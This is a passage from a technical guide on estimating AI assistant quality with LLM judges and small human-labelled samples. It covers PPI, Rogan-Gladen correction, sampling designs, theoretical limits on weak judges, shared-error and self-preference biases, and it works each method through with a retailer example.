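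Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the second term, which depends on the 100 human labels. Running the judge on another million outputs would shrink only the first.

The correction is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as staff labelled a random sample and nobody tuned the judge on it. A judge that passed every reply would give a pass rate of 100 percent on both sets, and the formula would return the staff's pass rate of 76 percent. But a bad judge can make the estimate less precise. If the retailer's judge flipped a coin for each reply, the margin of error would be 12.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the staff's labels alone.

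### Giving the judge less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, dealt with this by adding a weight, w, that sets how far the judge can move the estimate:

estimate = H + w × (S_rest − S_cal)

With w = 1 this is the plain correction, and with w = 0 it ignores the judge. The variance becomes

variance = w² × var(s) / (N − n) + var(h − w × s) / n

and the weight that makes it smallest is

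w = (1 − n/N) × cov(h, s) / var(s)

The covariance, cov(h, s), measures how far the two labels move together. Here it is the share of replies that both pass minus the product of the two pass rates, 0.72 − 0.76 × 0.84 = 0.0816. In the calibration sample var(s) is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.1344, so the weight is 0.99 × 0.0816 / 0.1344, or about 0.60. The estimate is 76 + 0.60 × (86 − 84) = 77.2 percent, with a margin of 7.2 points. (The version of the formula in *FAB-PPI* (2025) takes var(s) from all 10,000 judge labels. That gives a weight of 0.67 and an estimate of 77.3, with the same margin.)

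When labels are either correct or incorrect, a simpler calculation gives the same number. Staff upheld 72 of the judge's 84 passes, or 85.7 percent, and overturned 4 of its 16 fails, or 25 percent. If those rates hold for the other outputs, weighting them by the judge's pass and fail shares gives the share of correct replies as 0.86 × 85.7 + 0.14 × 25, which is again 77.2 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the best-weighted version has the lowest variance achievable for labels of this kind without further assumptions about the judge.

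The plain correction beats human labels alone only if the two rates are more than about 50 points apart. The retailer's rates are 61 points apart, so the correction helps a little.

### How many human labels the judge is worth

The *effective sample size* is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge:

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

The symbol ρ (rho) is the correlation between the human and synthetic labels, and its square is cov(h, s)² / (var(h) × var(s)). For the retailer, ρ² is 0.0816² / (0.1824 × 0.1344), or about 0.27, so the corrected score from 100 human labels is as precise as a score from about 137 human labels alone. The table applies the formula to other judges, still with 100 human labels out of 10,000 outputs and an assistant that is 76 percent correct.

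| ρ² | Effective sample size | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | 125 | 7.5 |
| 0.27 (the retailer's judge) | 137 | 7.2 |
| 0.4 | 166 | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | 246 | 5.3 |
| 0.8 | 481 | 3.8 |

A judge has to be very good before it can replace most of the human labels. The number of outputs it marks hardly matters. If the retailer ran its judge on 1,000 outputs instead of 10,000, the effective sample size would still be 132.

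Published tests have found gains of a similar size. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) hid most of the true labels in three datasets, then compared PPI++ with using the remaining true labels alone, over 250 random splits. PPI++ raised the effective sample size by about 50 percent for image classifiers, where the synthetic label was the classifier's own confidence, and by about as much for models that predict how mutations affect a protein, where the true labels were laboratory measurements. The third dataset, which is closest to the retailer's case, had 16,000 human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The gain there was only 20 to 25 percent with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and at most 35 percent with other judges. At the correlation of 0.18 that Xu and Sun's data showed for one chatbot, 100 human votes would give an effective sample size of about 103.

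The correction did somewhat better in a test on records of AI assistants' behaviour. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark 568 conversations as safe or risky. It marked 65.5 percent as risky, while experts marked 52.5 percent, and its labels had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. With 100 expert labels, the corrected estimates were as precise as estimates from 143 to 157 expert labels alone, depending on how the team chose which conversations to label.

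Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, or a kappa of about 0.6 for correct-or-incorrect labels. In simulations with 1,000 outputs, a judge at that level made the human labels worth 1.57 times as many on average, and 1.36 times as many in the worst case. Arawjo considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The retailer's judge falls between the two thresholds, so it is reasonable to decide based on cost. At five minutes per label and $60 an hour, 37 extra labels would cost $185, while one pass of the judge costs between $5.50 and $75. If the team has already built the judge, it may as well use it, but the saving wouldn't justify building one from scratch.

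### Correcting from the judge's error rates

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when a screening test misses some ill people and flags some healthy ones. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a formula for working back from the share of positive tests to the share of people who are ill. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and supplies a confidence interval and code. In the notation used earlier for judge bias, with p the share of good replies that the judge passes and q the share of bad replies that it fails, the formula is

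estimate = (S_rest + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

For the retailer, this is (0.86 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.947 + 0.5 − 1), or 80.5 percent, well above the 77.2 percent from PPI++.

The methods disagree because each adds a different multiple of the same 2-point gap to the staff's pass rate of 76 percent. The gap is the difference between the judge's pass rate on the other outputs (86 percent) and its pass rate on the calibration sample (84 percent).

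| Method | Multiple of the gap | Estimate | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 76.0% | 8.4 |
| PPI++ | 0.60 | 77.2% | 7.2 |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 78.0% | 7.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.24 | 80.5% | about 13 |

The Rogan-Gladen formula assumes that the judge's two error rates are the same everywhere, so it treats any change in the judge's score as a change in quality. Each point of quality moves this judge's score by 0.447 points, so the formula turns a 2-point gap into 4.5 points. But chance can easily produce a 2-point gap in a sample of 100, and most of what the formula magnifies is noise. Chen and colleagues prove that even plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples.

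A judge that looks accurate can still be useless for this purpose if the divisor p + q − 1 is small. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models mark each other's answers to a hard multiple-choice exam, MMLU-Pro, which made 56 pairs of judge and system. Only 6 pairs needed fewer human labels with a Rogan-Gladen-type correction than with people marking a random sample, and none did on a second exam with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its verdicts took four times as many human labels as doing without it. GPT-5.5 is usually right, so a judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate even though its p + q − 1 is small. These results count against the formula more than against the judges, because PPI++ would have given a poor judge a low weight instead of dividing by a small number.

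Rogan-Gladen has one advantage over PPI, which needs calibration labels from the same outputs that the team wants to score. With Rogan-Gladen, error rates measured on one version of the assistant could, in principle, correct the next version's score with no new labels. This works if the judge's verdict depends only on whether a reply is correct. In the earlier example, both versions were 76 percent correct, but the judge scored the first at 84 percent and the second at 88 because the second wrote more smoothly. Using the first version's error rates to correct the second's score gives (0.88 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.447, or 85 percent, so the correction increases the false improvement from 4 points to 9.

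Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with real judges. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, p + q − 1 for the judge Mistral Large was 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3. One comparison that reused a single set of error rates ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence. Fiedler suggests checking that p + q − 1 is similar for both systems before sharing labels between them, but that check requires human labels for both, and sharing was meant to reduce how many are needed.

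### When there are very few labels

PPI++ is guaranteed to do no worse than human labels alone only when the sample is large. In small samples, the weight is an uncertain estimate. The retailer's weight depends on the 16 replies that the judge failed, and chance alone could have put it anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. With 15 labels, there is about a 10 percent chance that the sample contains no fails, in which case the formula for the weight divides by zero. Arawjo cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that PPI sometimes does worse than ordinary statistics when labels are very scarce.

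Arawjo's minimum of 30 human labels applies to each version or group the team wants to compare. The paper's software, evalstats, does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 labels. It also moves the weight towards a safer value when there are too few labels to estimate it well. In several million simulated trials with biased judges, the corrected tests kept false findings near the intended 5 percent.

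Perfect agreement on a small sample can make the margin of error misleadingly small. If the judge matched staff on all 30 labels, the correction would be zero and the margin would shrink to 0.7 points. But a judge that errs on 9 percent of replies still has about a 6 percent chance of matching all 30. Arawjo suggests adding two invented labels to the sample, one for a reply the judge wrongly passes and one for a reply it wrongly fails. The two errors cancel out in the bias estimate but keep the margin from shrinking too far.

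Merad and colleagues set a higher minimum of about 50 labels for the usual margin formula in GLIDE, their software library. Below that they recommend the bootstrap, which redraws the sample many times and measures how much the estimate changes. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items because they were too narrow in nearly every case tested. But Arawjo tested ordinary scores without a judge, and the main simulation that Merad and colleagues report used 500 human labels, so it doesn't show that their bootstrap works with 30. A team with 30 labels is probably better off labelling another 20 outputs than choosing between the two recommendations.

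Some newer methods give guarantees that hold at any sample size, not just for large samples. Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, use imaginary bets to test whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each human label arrives, bets some of the money that the failure rate is below the limit. If the rate is above the limit, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5 percent. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the system's failure rate is below the limit.

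Their method, R-AutoEval+, runs many such gamblers side by side, each giving the judge a different weight, and moves money towards those that are winning. In an example with a true failure rate of 10 percent and a limit of 12 percent, the weight settled near 0.9 for a judge that was right 99 percent of the time, near 0.5 for one that was right 90 percent of the time, and at 0 for one that was right 70 percent of the time. Park and colleagues prove that, if the team tolerates only a small enough risk of error, the method needs on average no more human labels than either plain PPI or using human labels alone.

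Another approach accepts a little bias in exchange for a steadier estimate. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and judge error rates that best explain all the labels together, but allow the error rates to vary only within a range calculated from the human labels. The retailer's judge failed 12 of 24 bad replies, so the method would assume that it fails between about 39 and 61 percent of all bad replies. Because these are 75 percent ranges, they will exclude the true rate fairly often, which causes the bias. The method cut the average squared error by up to 9 percent compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. That shrinks a typical error by less than 5 percent, too little to matter to the retailer. A version that separates outputs by the judge's confidence cut the squared error by up to 30 percent,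 with the largest gains when labels were few.

Every method performs worse when the judge's error rates have to be learned from a small sample. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared several tests, including PPI, using 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. All of them did worse than an idealised test that was given the exact error rates.

### A judge that liked long answers

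The correction can matter more for a comparison than for a single score. Arawjo gives the example of a student building a practice tool for job interviews. The tool's written feedback is too long, so the student adds style rules to the prompt. The student then has a judge score the old and new feedback for 60 practice sessions on a 25-point scale. The new feedback scores 0.08 points lower, with a 95 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.98, and the student nearly drops the change.

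The student then labels 15 random sessions under both prompts without knowing which prompt is which. The judge agrees with these labels very well (0.83 out of a perfect 1), but after correction the new prompt is ahead by 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge had been giving longer feedback higher scores, and the new prompt makes the feedback shorter. Arawjo simulated the scores with a true gain of 1.5 points and a length bias that almost exactly cancels it, so the example was bound to work, and it uses half as many labels as Arawjo recommends. It still shows how a judge can agree well with human labels but miss a real improvement. The student didn't need to suspect a length bias, because they used the labels to measure the judge's error separately for each prompt.

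### Choosing which outputs people label

A simple random sample is the safe default, and every calculation so far assumes one. A team can sometimes get a more precise estimate from the same number of human labels by sampling some outputs at higher rates than others, provided it knows how likely each output was to be chosen.

*Stratified sampling* splits the outputs into groups, draws at random within each, and weights each group's result by its share of the total. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's exam answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels allocated in proportion to group size, the typical error was 2.46 points. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points and would need roughly 50 more labels to match the stratified sample. When they gave each group the same number of labels, the error rose to 4.56 points, because most answers fell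 into one or two large groups that then got too few labels. *Neyman allocation* gives more labels to groups that are large or whose labels vary a lot. Here its error was 2.41 points, hardly better than proportional allocation, even though it used the true variation within each group, which a team wouldn't know.

Equal allocation wouldn't help the retailer either. If staff label 50 of the judge's passes and 50 of its fails, and the team weights the two groups at 86 and 14 percent, the margin is 8.5 points, slightly wider than with 100 random labels and no judge. Under Neyman allocation, staff would label about 83 passes and 17 fails, close to the 86 and 14 expected from a random draw.

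Grouping by topic or customer type can help more, because a judge may be reliable on delivery questions and poor on refunds. In the safety test by Merad and colleagues, grouping conversations by domain, such as finance or programming, gave the narrowest intervals. They advise at least 50 labels per group, which would limit the retailer to two groups. Their test split 100 labels among five groups, and its intervals still contained the true rate as often as they should, so the advice may be somewhat cautious.

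*Active sampling* collects human labels at a higher rate where the judge's confidence is low. Suppose the retailer's judge reports low confidence on 2,000 of the 10,000 replies. The team gives each of these a 2.5 percent chance of going to staff and each of the other 8,000 a 0.625 percent chance, so staff can expect about 50 from each group. Say they get exactly 50 from each, and mark 26 of the low-confidence replies and 41 of the others correct. The plain average is 67 percent, which is far too low because half of the sample comes from the hardest fifth of the replies.

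To undo this, the team divides each label by its chance of selection. An unsure reply then stands for 1 / 0.025 = 40 replies and a confident one for 1 / 0.00625 = 160, so the estimate is (26 × 40 + 41 × 160) / 10,000, or 76 percent. PPI uses the same weights, but applies them to the differences between the human and judge labels:

estimate = average judge score on all N outputs + (1/N) × sum of (h − s) / π

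The sum runs over the labelled outputs, and π is each one's chance of selection. Every output needs a chance above zero, because the sample can't represent outputs that could never be selected. Very small chances are also risky. A reply with a 0.05 percent chance would, if drawn, count as 2,000 replies, and a single disagreement on it would move the score by 20 points. Setting a sensible minimum chance for every output avoids this.

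Active sampling works well only if the judge's confidence helps predict its errors. Merad and colleagues asked their judge to rate its confidence from one to ten, and sampling by that rating did no better than grouping by domain. GLIDE supports all three sampling methods and their corrections. evalstats is simpler for comparing versions, since it draws the random sample, reports ρ² and chooses the test, but it doesn't offer active sampling.

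The weights matter even when no one set out to sample unevenly. Websites that rank chatbots by visitors' votes often show new or closely matched models more, because those comparisons are more informative. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that ignoring this uneven sampling can give a wrong ranking, however many votes come in, if the usual scoring model doesn't describe people's preferences exactly. Dividing each vote by the chance that its pair was shown corrects the ranking. The site's operators know those chances because their own software sets them.

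### Labels that nobody drew at random

A team can't reweight hand-picked labels, because it doesn't know each item's chance of being selected. Suppose the retailer labels 100 replies that customers complained about instead of a random sample. The judge passes 80 of them and staff pass 40. The plain correction subtracts that 40-point gap from the judge's overall 86 percent and produces an estimate of 46 percent, when the true figure is around 76. PPI++ doesn't help, because it starts from the staff's 40 percent and can add at most 6 points, the difference between the judge's pass rates on the complaints and overall. Labeling a thousand complaints would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be wrong by about as much.

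A small departure from random sampling can do nearly as much damage. Suppose staff receive the original 100 random replies but skip ten hard ones, eight of which the judge wrongly passed. Among the remaining 90, the judge wrongly passes four and wrongly fails four, so its bias seems to be zero and the plain correction returns the raw score of 86 percent. Staff therefore need to label every reply in the sample, including the hard ones, or at least record how many they skipped.

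Users choose which messages to rate with a click, and they may also judge them differently from crowdworkers. On Meta's research chatbot, users were about 20 points harsher than crowdworkers on the messages users chose to rate. A judge that matched the crowdworkers exactly would have no error to correct, but correcting it with the clicks would still lower its score by about 20 points.

Old labels can fail in the same way. Merad and colleagues think teams break this assumption most often, typically by correcting this month's score with labels from an earlier batch. If customers now ask about a sale that hadn't started then, the earlier sample contains none of the judge's mistakes on those questions. Boyeau and colleagues derive versions of the correction for cases where the labelled and unlabelled inputs differ, but the team would have to know how the mix of requests has changed, and it still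 couldn't estimate the judge's mistakes on a topic missing from the labels.

The retailer can make better use of complaints, clicks and old labels in the tuning set, where a large supply of failures helps it rewrite the judge's instruction. It needs a fresh random sample for the score, and 100 labels cost about $500 in staff time.

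## When the labelling model is no better than the system it marks

The retailer's judge made 100 human labels equivalent to 137. Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge makes mistakes at least as often as the system under test, it can't make 100 human labels equivalent to more than 200, even with a cleverer correction or a few million more synthetic labels. A test that needs 1,000 human labels without a judge therefore still needs at least 500 with such a judge. The limit matters most to companies testing a new model that is better than any model they could use to judge it.

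### When the limit applies

The theorem has four conditions:

1. The human and synthetic labels are both either correct or incorrect.
2. The outputs with human labels are a random sample, and so are the extra outputs that have only synthetic labels.
3. The correction is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average whatever the judge's error rates, and it uses only the labels, not the content of the requests.
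4. The judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the system under test is right.

The fourth condition represents the idea that the judge is no more accurate than the system. The match is exact on yes-or-no questions, because a judge that marks replies against its own answers agrees with people as often as those answers are right. On other tasks, the comparison makes sense only if judging a reply is about as hard as writing one.

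The theorem does not limit methods that accept some bias, such as the one by Shen and colleagues, because the third condition excludes them. Dorner and colleagues also relax the first condition for prediction-powered inference, proving the same limit when the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict, under a matching version of the fourth condition.

### From correlation to savings

The saving depends on how well the judge's labels predict the human ones. In prediction-powered inference with very many synthetic labels, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the term var(h − w × s) / n, in the notation used earlier. Expanding the variance gives

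var(h − w × s) = var(h) − 2w × cov(h, s) + w² × var(s)

The variance is smallest when w = cov(h, s) / var(s), where it equals var(h) × (1 − ρ²), with ρ the correlation between the human labels h and the judge's labels s. The judge's labels account for a share ρ² of the variation in the human labels, and only more human labels can average out the rest. So n human labels combined with the judge's labels give the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) human labels alone, which is twice as many when ρ² is 0.5. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other method meeting the conditions can do better.

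The other half of the proof shows that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 under the fourth condition. Let b be the system's true score and d the share of outputs on which the judge and people disagree. If d is no larger than the system's failure rate, 1 − b, a step in the proof implies

n / (1 − ρ²) ≤ n × 2b(1 − b) / d

If a judge errs exactly as often as the system fails, then d = 1 − b and the right-hand side becomes n × 2b. Since b can't exceed 1, this is at most twice the number of labels, n. A judge that errs more often can't do better.

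Suppose an assistant gives 100 bad replies in 10,000, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, the judge catches every bad reply, and its mistakes are all good replies that it wrongly fails. Half of the 200 replies it fails are then bad. The team wants to know how common bad replies are, but the judge's false alarms are just as common, and staff checking a random sample of 100 replies would see only about two of the 200. With the judge's help, the human labels are worth 1.98 times their number, just under the limit.

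Staff could instead read all 200 replies that the judge failed and find the 100 bad ones. This breaks the second condition, because the sample is no longer random, but it can save a lot of work if the judge misses no bad replies. The team has to check that it doesn't. To be 95 percent sure that fewer than about 30 bad replies remain among the 9,800 that the judge passed, staff would have to label 1,000 of those and find no bad ones.

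The limit of two doesn't apply to the retailer yet, because its judge agrees with staff on 84 percent of replies and the assistant is right on only 76 percent. The formula gives a ceiling of 2 × 0.76 × 0.24 / 0.16, or 2.28, well above the judge's actual 1.37. But a judge whose error rates stay the same loses value as the system improves. If the assistant improved to 95 percent, this judge would agree with staff on 92.5 percent of replies, and the limit would apply. With the judge's help, 100 human labels would then be worth only about 116.

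### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

A weak judge saves little labelling work, and without human labels to correct it, it can also produce misleading results. Suppose the retailer compares two versions of its assistant on five yes-or-no questions and uses the judge's answers as the answer key.

| Question | Correct answer | Judge | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I return a sale item? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
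| Do the tags have to be on? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Will I get cash back for it? | No | No | No | No |
| Do I pay for return postage? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does store credit expire? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| True score | | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Score under the judge's key | | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Version B is perfect and comes last. Both versions get everything right that the judge does, so the only questions that separate them are ones on which the judge is wrong. On those, a version gains a point by repeating the judge's mistake and loses one by being right. Dorner and colleagues prove that this happens with any number of yes-or-no questions if every system is right wherever the judge is. A system's score under the judge's key is then

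judge's accuracy + 1 − system's accuracy

which falls as the system improves. For version A this gives 0.6 + 1 − 0.8, or 0.8.

Most real comparisons would not satisfy this assumption, but Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research in which the better of two classifiers was also right on most of the items the worse one got right. The reversal also weakens when a question has many possible answers. If version A had given a different wrong answer from the judge's on the last question, both versions would have scored three out of five.

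To illustrate the effect, Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which GPT-4 was 84 percent accurate. They created hypothetical improved versions of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet, by correcting some of its wrong answers. Scoring with GPT-4's key ranked these versions badly out of order, as did scoring ten real models with Llama-3 70B's key.

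They also tried a judge that was right only 60 percent of the time but picked its wrong answers at random. It ranked the models almost perfectly. Random mistakes lowered every system's score by about the same amount, while GPT-4's mistakes lowered the better systems' scores more. A judge's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it ranks systems, unless the team also knows whether the judge's mistakes overlap with the systems' mistakes.

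When the system is better than the judge, human labels can still correct the judge's score, but the judge's labels add very little. If the system is right on every question the judge gets right, then on yes-or-no questions the judge marks all of the system's wrong answers as correct. Dorner and colleagues show that in this case, 100 human labels combined with the judge's labels are worth at most 112.5 human labels alone.

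### Savings measured on real models

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving for real models on two public tests. For MMLU, they took answers from a public leaderboard in July 2024, replaced the answer key with a judge's answers, and measured how closely the resulting marks correlated with the true ones. For MT-Bench, they used experts' preferences between answers from six chatbots, with GPT-4 as the judge, and left out ties.

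On MMLU, the best possible saving stayed below a factor of two, and often far below, except when the leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It didn't reach two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, it came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

Two refinements helped a little. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of single answers, the savings factor rose for every system but exceeded two only for the weakest. Measuring each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately gave a factor above two on 6 subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and on none when GPT-4 judged Claude.

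These models are now well out of date, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used. More recent tests of prediction-powered inference also fit the theorem. The largest gain Merad and colleagues measured with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge was 57 percent.

### Giving the judge something the system lacks

Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can exceed the limit if its task is easier than the system's. The limit rises as the judge's disagreements with people become rarer relative to the system's failures. For an assistant that is 90 percent correct and a judge that disagrees with staff on 2 percent of replies, the limit is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02, or 9.

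The judge can gain an advantage over the system it marks from a verified reference answer, the right source document or a tool. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test in which AI agents build financial models, gives its judge the relevant parts of expert-written marking criteria and tools for searching official company filings and reading spreadsheets. Extra computing time can also help. GPT-4, for example, accepted fewer wrong solutions to mathematics problems after solving the problems itself.

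*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how reference answers affect a model judge's agreement with human markers. The study used 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and 160 new questions about business and finance, each of which took experts about an hour to write and answer. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts marked each answer. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with one written by a person. The table gives each judge's kappa with the analysts, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

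| Judge | Own answer right: no reference | Own answer right: human reference | Own answer wrong: no reference | Own answer wrong: own reference | Own answer wrong: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

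Without a reference, three of these four judges did much worse on questions they had answered wrongly themselves, and the fourth, Yi, did poorly whether its own answer was right or wrong. Giving the judges their own answers as references made little difference on the questions they had got wrong, which isn't surprising, since those references were wrong. Human-written references brought every judge to at least 0.57. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the analysts more when given good references than GPT-4o did when given references written by a model.

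The result makes the human references look somewhat better than they are, because the analysts saw the same references when they marked. An error in a reference would have misled both the judge and the analysts it was supposed to match. Krumdick and colleagues had each new answer checked at least twice, so there were probably few such errors.

Model-written references for hard questions are much less reliable. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 references that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. In one, GPT-4 used the right formula for the area of a triangle but made a sign error and got 0 instead of 3. A judge that relied on this reference would mark correct answers wrong.

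*VADE* (2026), which generates professional tasks for testing AI agents, gives its judge a reference analysis and the supporting evidence. A finance reviewer and a legal reviewer graded 60 answers from the same material without seeing the judge's rulings. They agreed with the judge on 96.7 percent of 632 items but on only 81.7 percent of whole answers, because an answer passes only if every item passes.

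The item counts imply a ρ² of about 0.59, so with the judge each human label would be worth about 2.4 labels without it. The theorem allows a factor above two here because the judge agreed with the reviewers on more than 92 percent of the items, and the reviewers passed only 92 percent. For whole answers the factor is only about 1.7. These figures are rough because the judge had passed half of the 60 answers and failed the other half, which isn't the mix that would occur in practice. Even with the reference, the judge passed 13 of the 51 items that the reviewers failed.

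A human reference helps less when experts disagree about the answer. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) collected 137 financial models that professional analysts had built for 65 companies, then graded one analyst's model against another's for the same company. Revenue forecasts and discount rates depend on judgement, and the analysts' values varied within a defensible range. A judge that marks every departure from one expert's forecast as an error measures agreement with that expert rather than quality. The retailer has this problem with the tone of its replies, but not with its 30-day deadline.

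### Does the judge have to know the answer itself?

Krumdick and colleagues' table suggests that judges fail because they don't know the answer. But the questions a judge gets wrong are also harder for the other models, so more of the answers to them are wrong, and judges often accept wrong answers to easy questions too. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two explanations. They had 11 models judge answers that three mostly smaller models had written to questions from 21 subtasks.

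On MMLU-Pro, the judges' F1 scores were 86 to 91 on questions that they could answer themselves and 33 to 55 on questions that they couldn't. A judge could produce that gap by marking every answer as correct without reading any of them. Its F1 score would be 2a / (1 + a), where a is the share of answers that are correct. This is 89 if 80 percent of the answers are correct, and 33 if 20 percent are.

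The judges did mark too many answers correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points when averaged over the main datasets. Lin and colleagues found that, after controlling for whether the judged answer was right, a judge's success at answering a question correlated below 0.3 with its success at judging it in 25 of 33 cases. Knowing the answer still helps, but less than the raw scores suggest. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 identified only about 60 percent of the wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that they had answered correctly themselves.

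So a team shouldn't choose a judge by its exam results alone. Lin and colleagues made better use of the judges' knowledge by giving each one its own earlier answer as a reference. This raised the correlation between answering well and judging well by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, the references improved verdicts only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions, because weaker judges were comparing replies with references that were usually wrong.

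The problem is clearest in specialist work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90 percent. Another model's grades differed substantially from the examiners'. This was one exam and the models are no longer current, but a company building a legal assistant should expect similar problems if its labelling model couldn't pass the exam either.

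### When two models make the same mistakes

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the system will tend to overrate it. Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. Two judges mark it by comparing its answers with their own, and each judge also gets 20 questions wrong. One judge's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, while the other makes 15 of its mistakes on the same questions as the assistant.

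| | Unrelated mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the judge catches | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Right answers it wrongly fails | 16 of 80 | 5 of 80 |
| Score it gives the assistant | 68% | 90% |

Both judges agree with people 80 percent of the time, but one scores the assistant 12 points too low and the other 10 points too high. When a judge makes the same factual error as the assistant, it marks the false answer correct, and no amount of further synthetic labelling will reveal the error. Models plausibly share many such errors because they are trained on much of the same text, including popular misconceptions and outdated facts.

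Suppose three judges all make the same 15 mistakes, and each makes five more that the others don't. A majority vote corrects only the mistakes they don't share. The panel's accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent, but all three judges still pass the same 15 of the assistant's 20 wrong answers. Krumdick and colleagues used a majority of five runs for every verdict in their study, and this didn't make the judges reliable on questions they couldn't answer.

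In the chatbot comparisons by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 disagreed with people in about 15 percent of cases and with the other models in only about 5 percent. With two possible verdicts, another model must give the same verdict as GPT-4 in at least two thirds of the cases where GPT-4 disagrees with people, though the two figures come from slightly different sets of comparisons.

Newer work often reports agreement between judges as a check. In *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial exams, Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 128 answers from each model as a second judge. Its scores correlated at 0.94 with the first judge's, and using them changed no model's rank. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on which of the two judges the team picks, but not that either judge is right, because two judges that make the same mistakes would also agree. Using a different type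 of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) says in its subtitle that the two types are "Wrong in the Same Places".

Some methods weight a panel's votes by each judge's estimated reliability. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* estimates reliability from the judges' comparisons, without human labels, and improved agreement with human preferences on several public benchmarks. This can reduce the influence of an erratic judge. But if nearly all the judges share a mistake, such a method cannot distinguish it from a correct verdict, and may well treat the one judge that gets it right as unreliable. The retailer's random sample of human labels is better protection, because staff who know the shop's rules are unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model.

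### Do judges prefer their own answers?

*Self-preference* is a judge model's tendency to favour its own answers. Researchers have often measured it by having a model compare its own wrong answer with another model's right one. In one such test on MMLU, Qwen 2.5 72B favoured its own wrong answer 62 percent of the time.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that the judge couldn't answer any of these questions, so it might have chosen the wrong answer whichever model wrote it. They repeated four earlier studies with a control that replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Qwen favoured these replacements about 43 percent of the time. Only the remaining 19 points can count as self-preference, and they come from 50 questions.

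Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured exceeded this baseline. Most of the measured self-preference came from judges' trouble with questions they can't answer. The excess was still statistically significant in about half of the tests, and larger models tended to show more of it. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points more than other models' wrong answers, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B favoured its own less.

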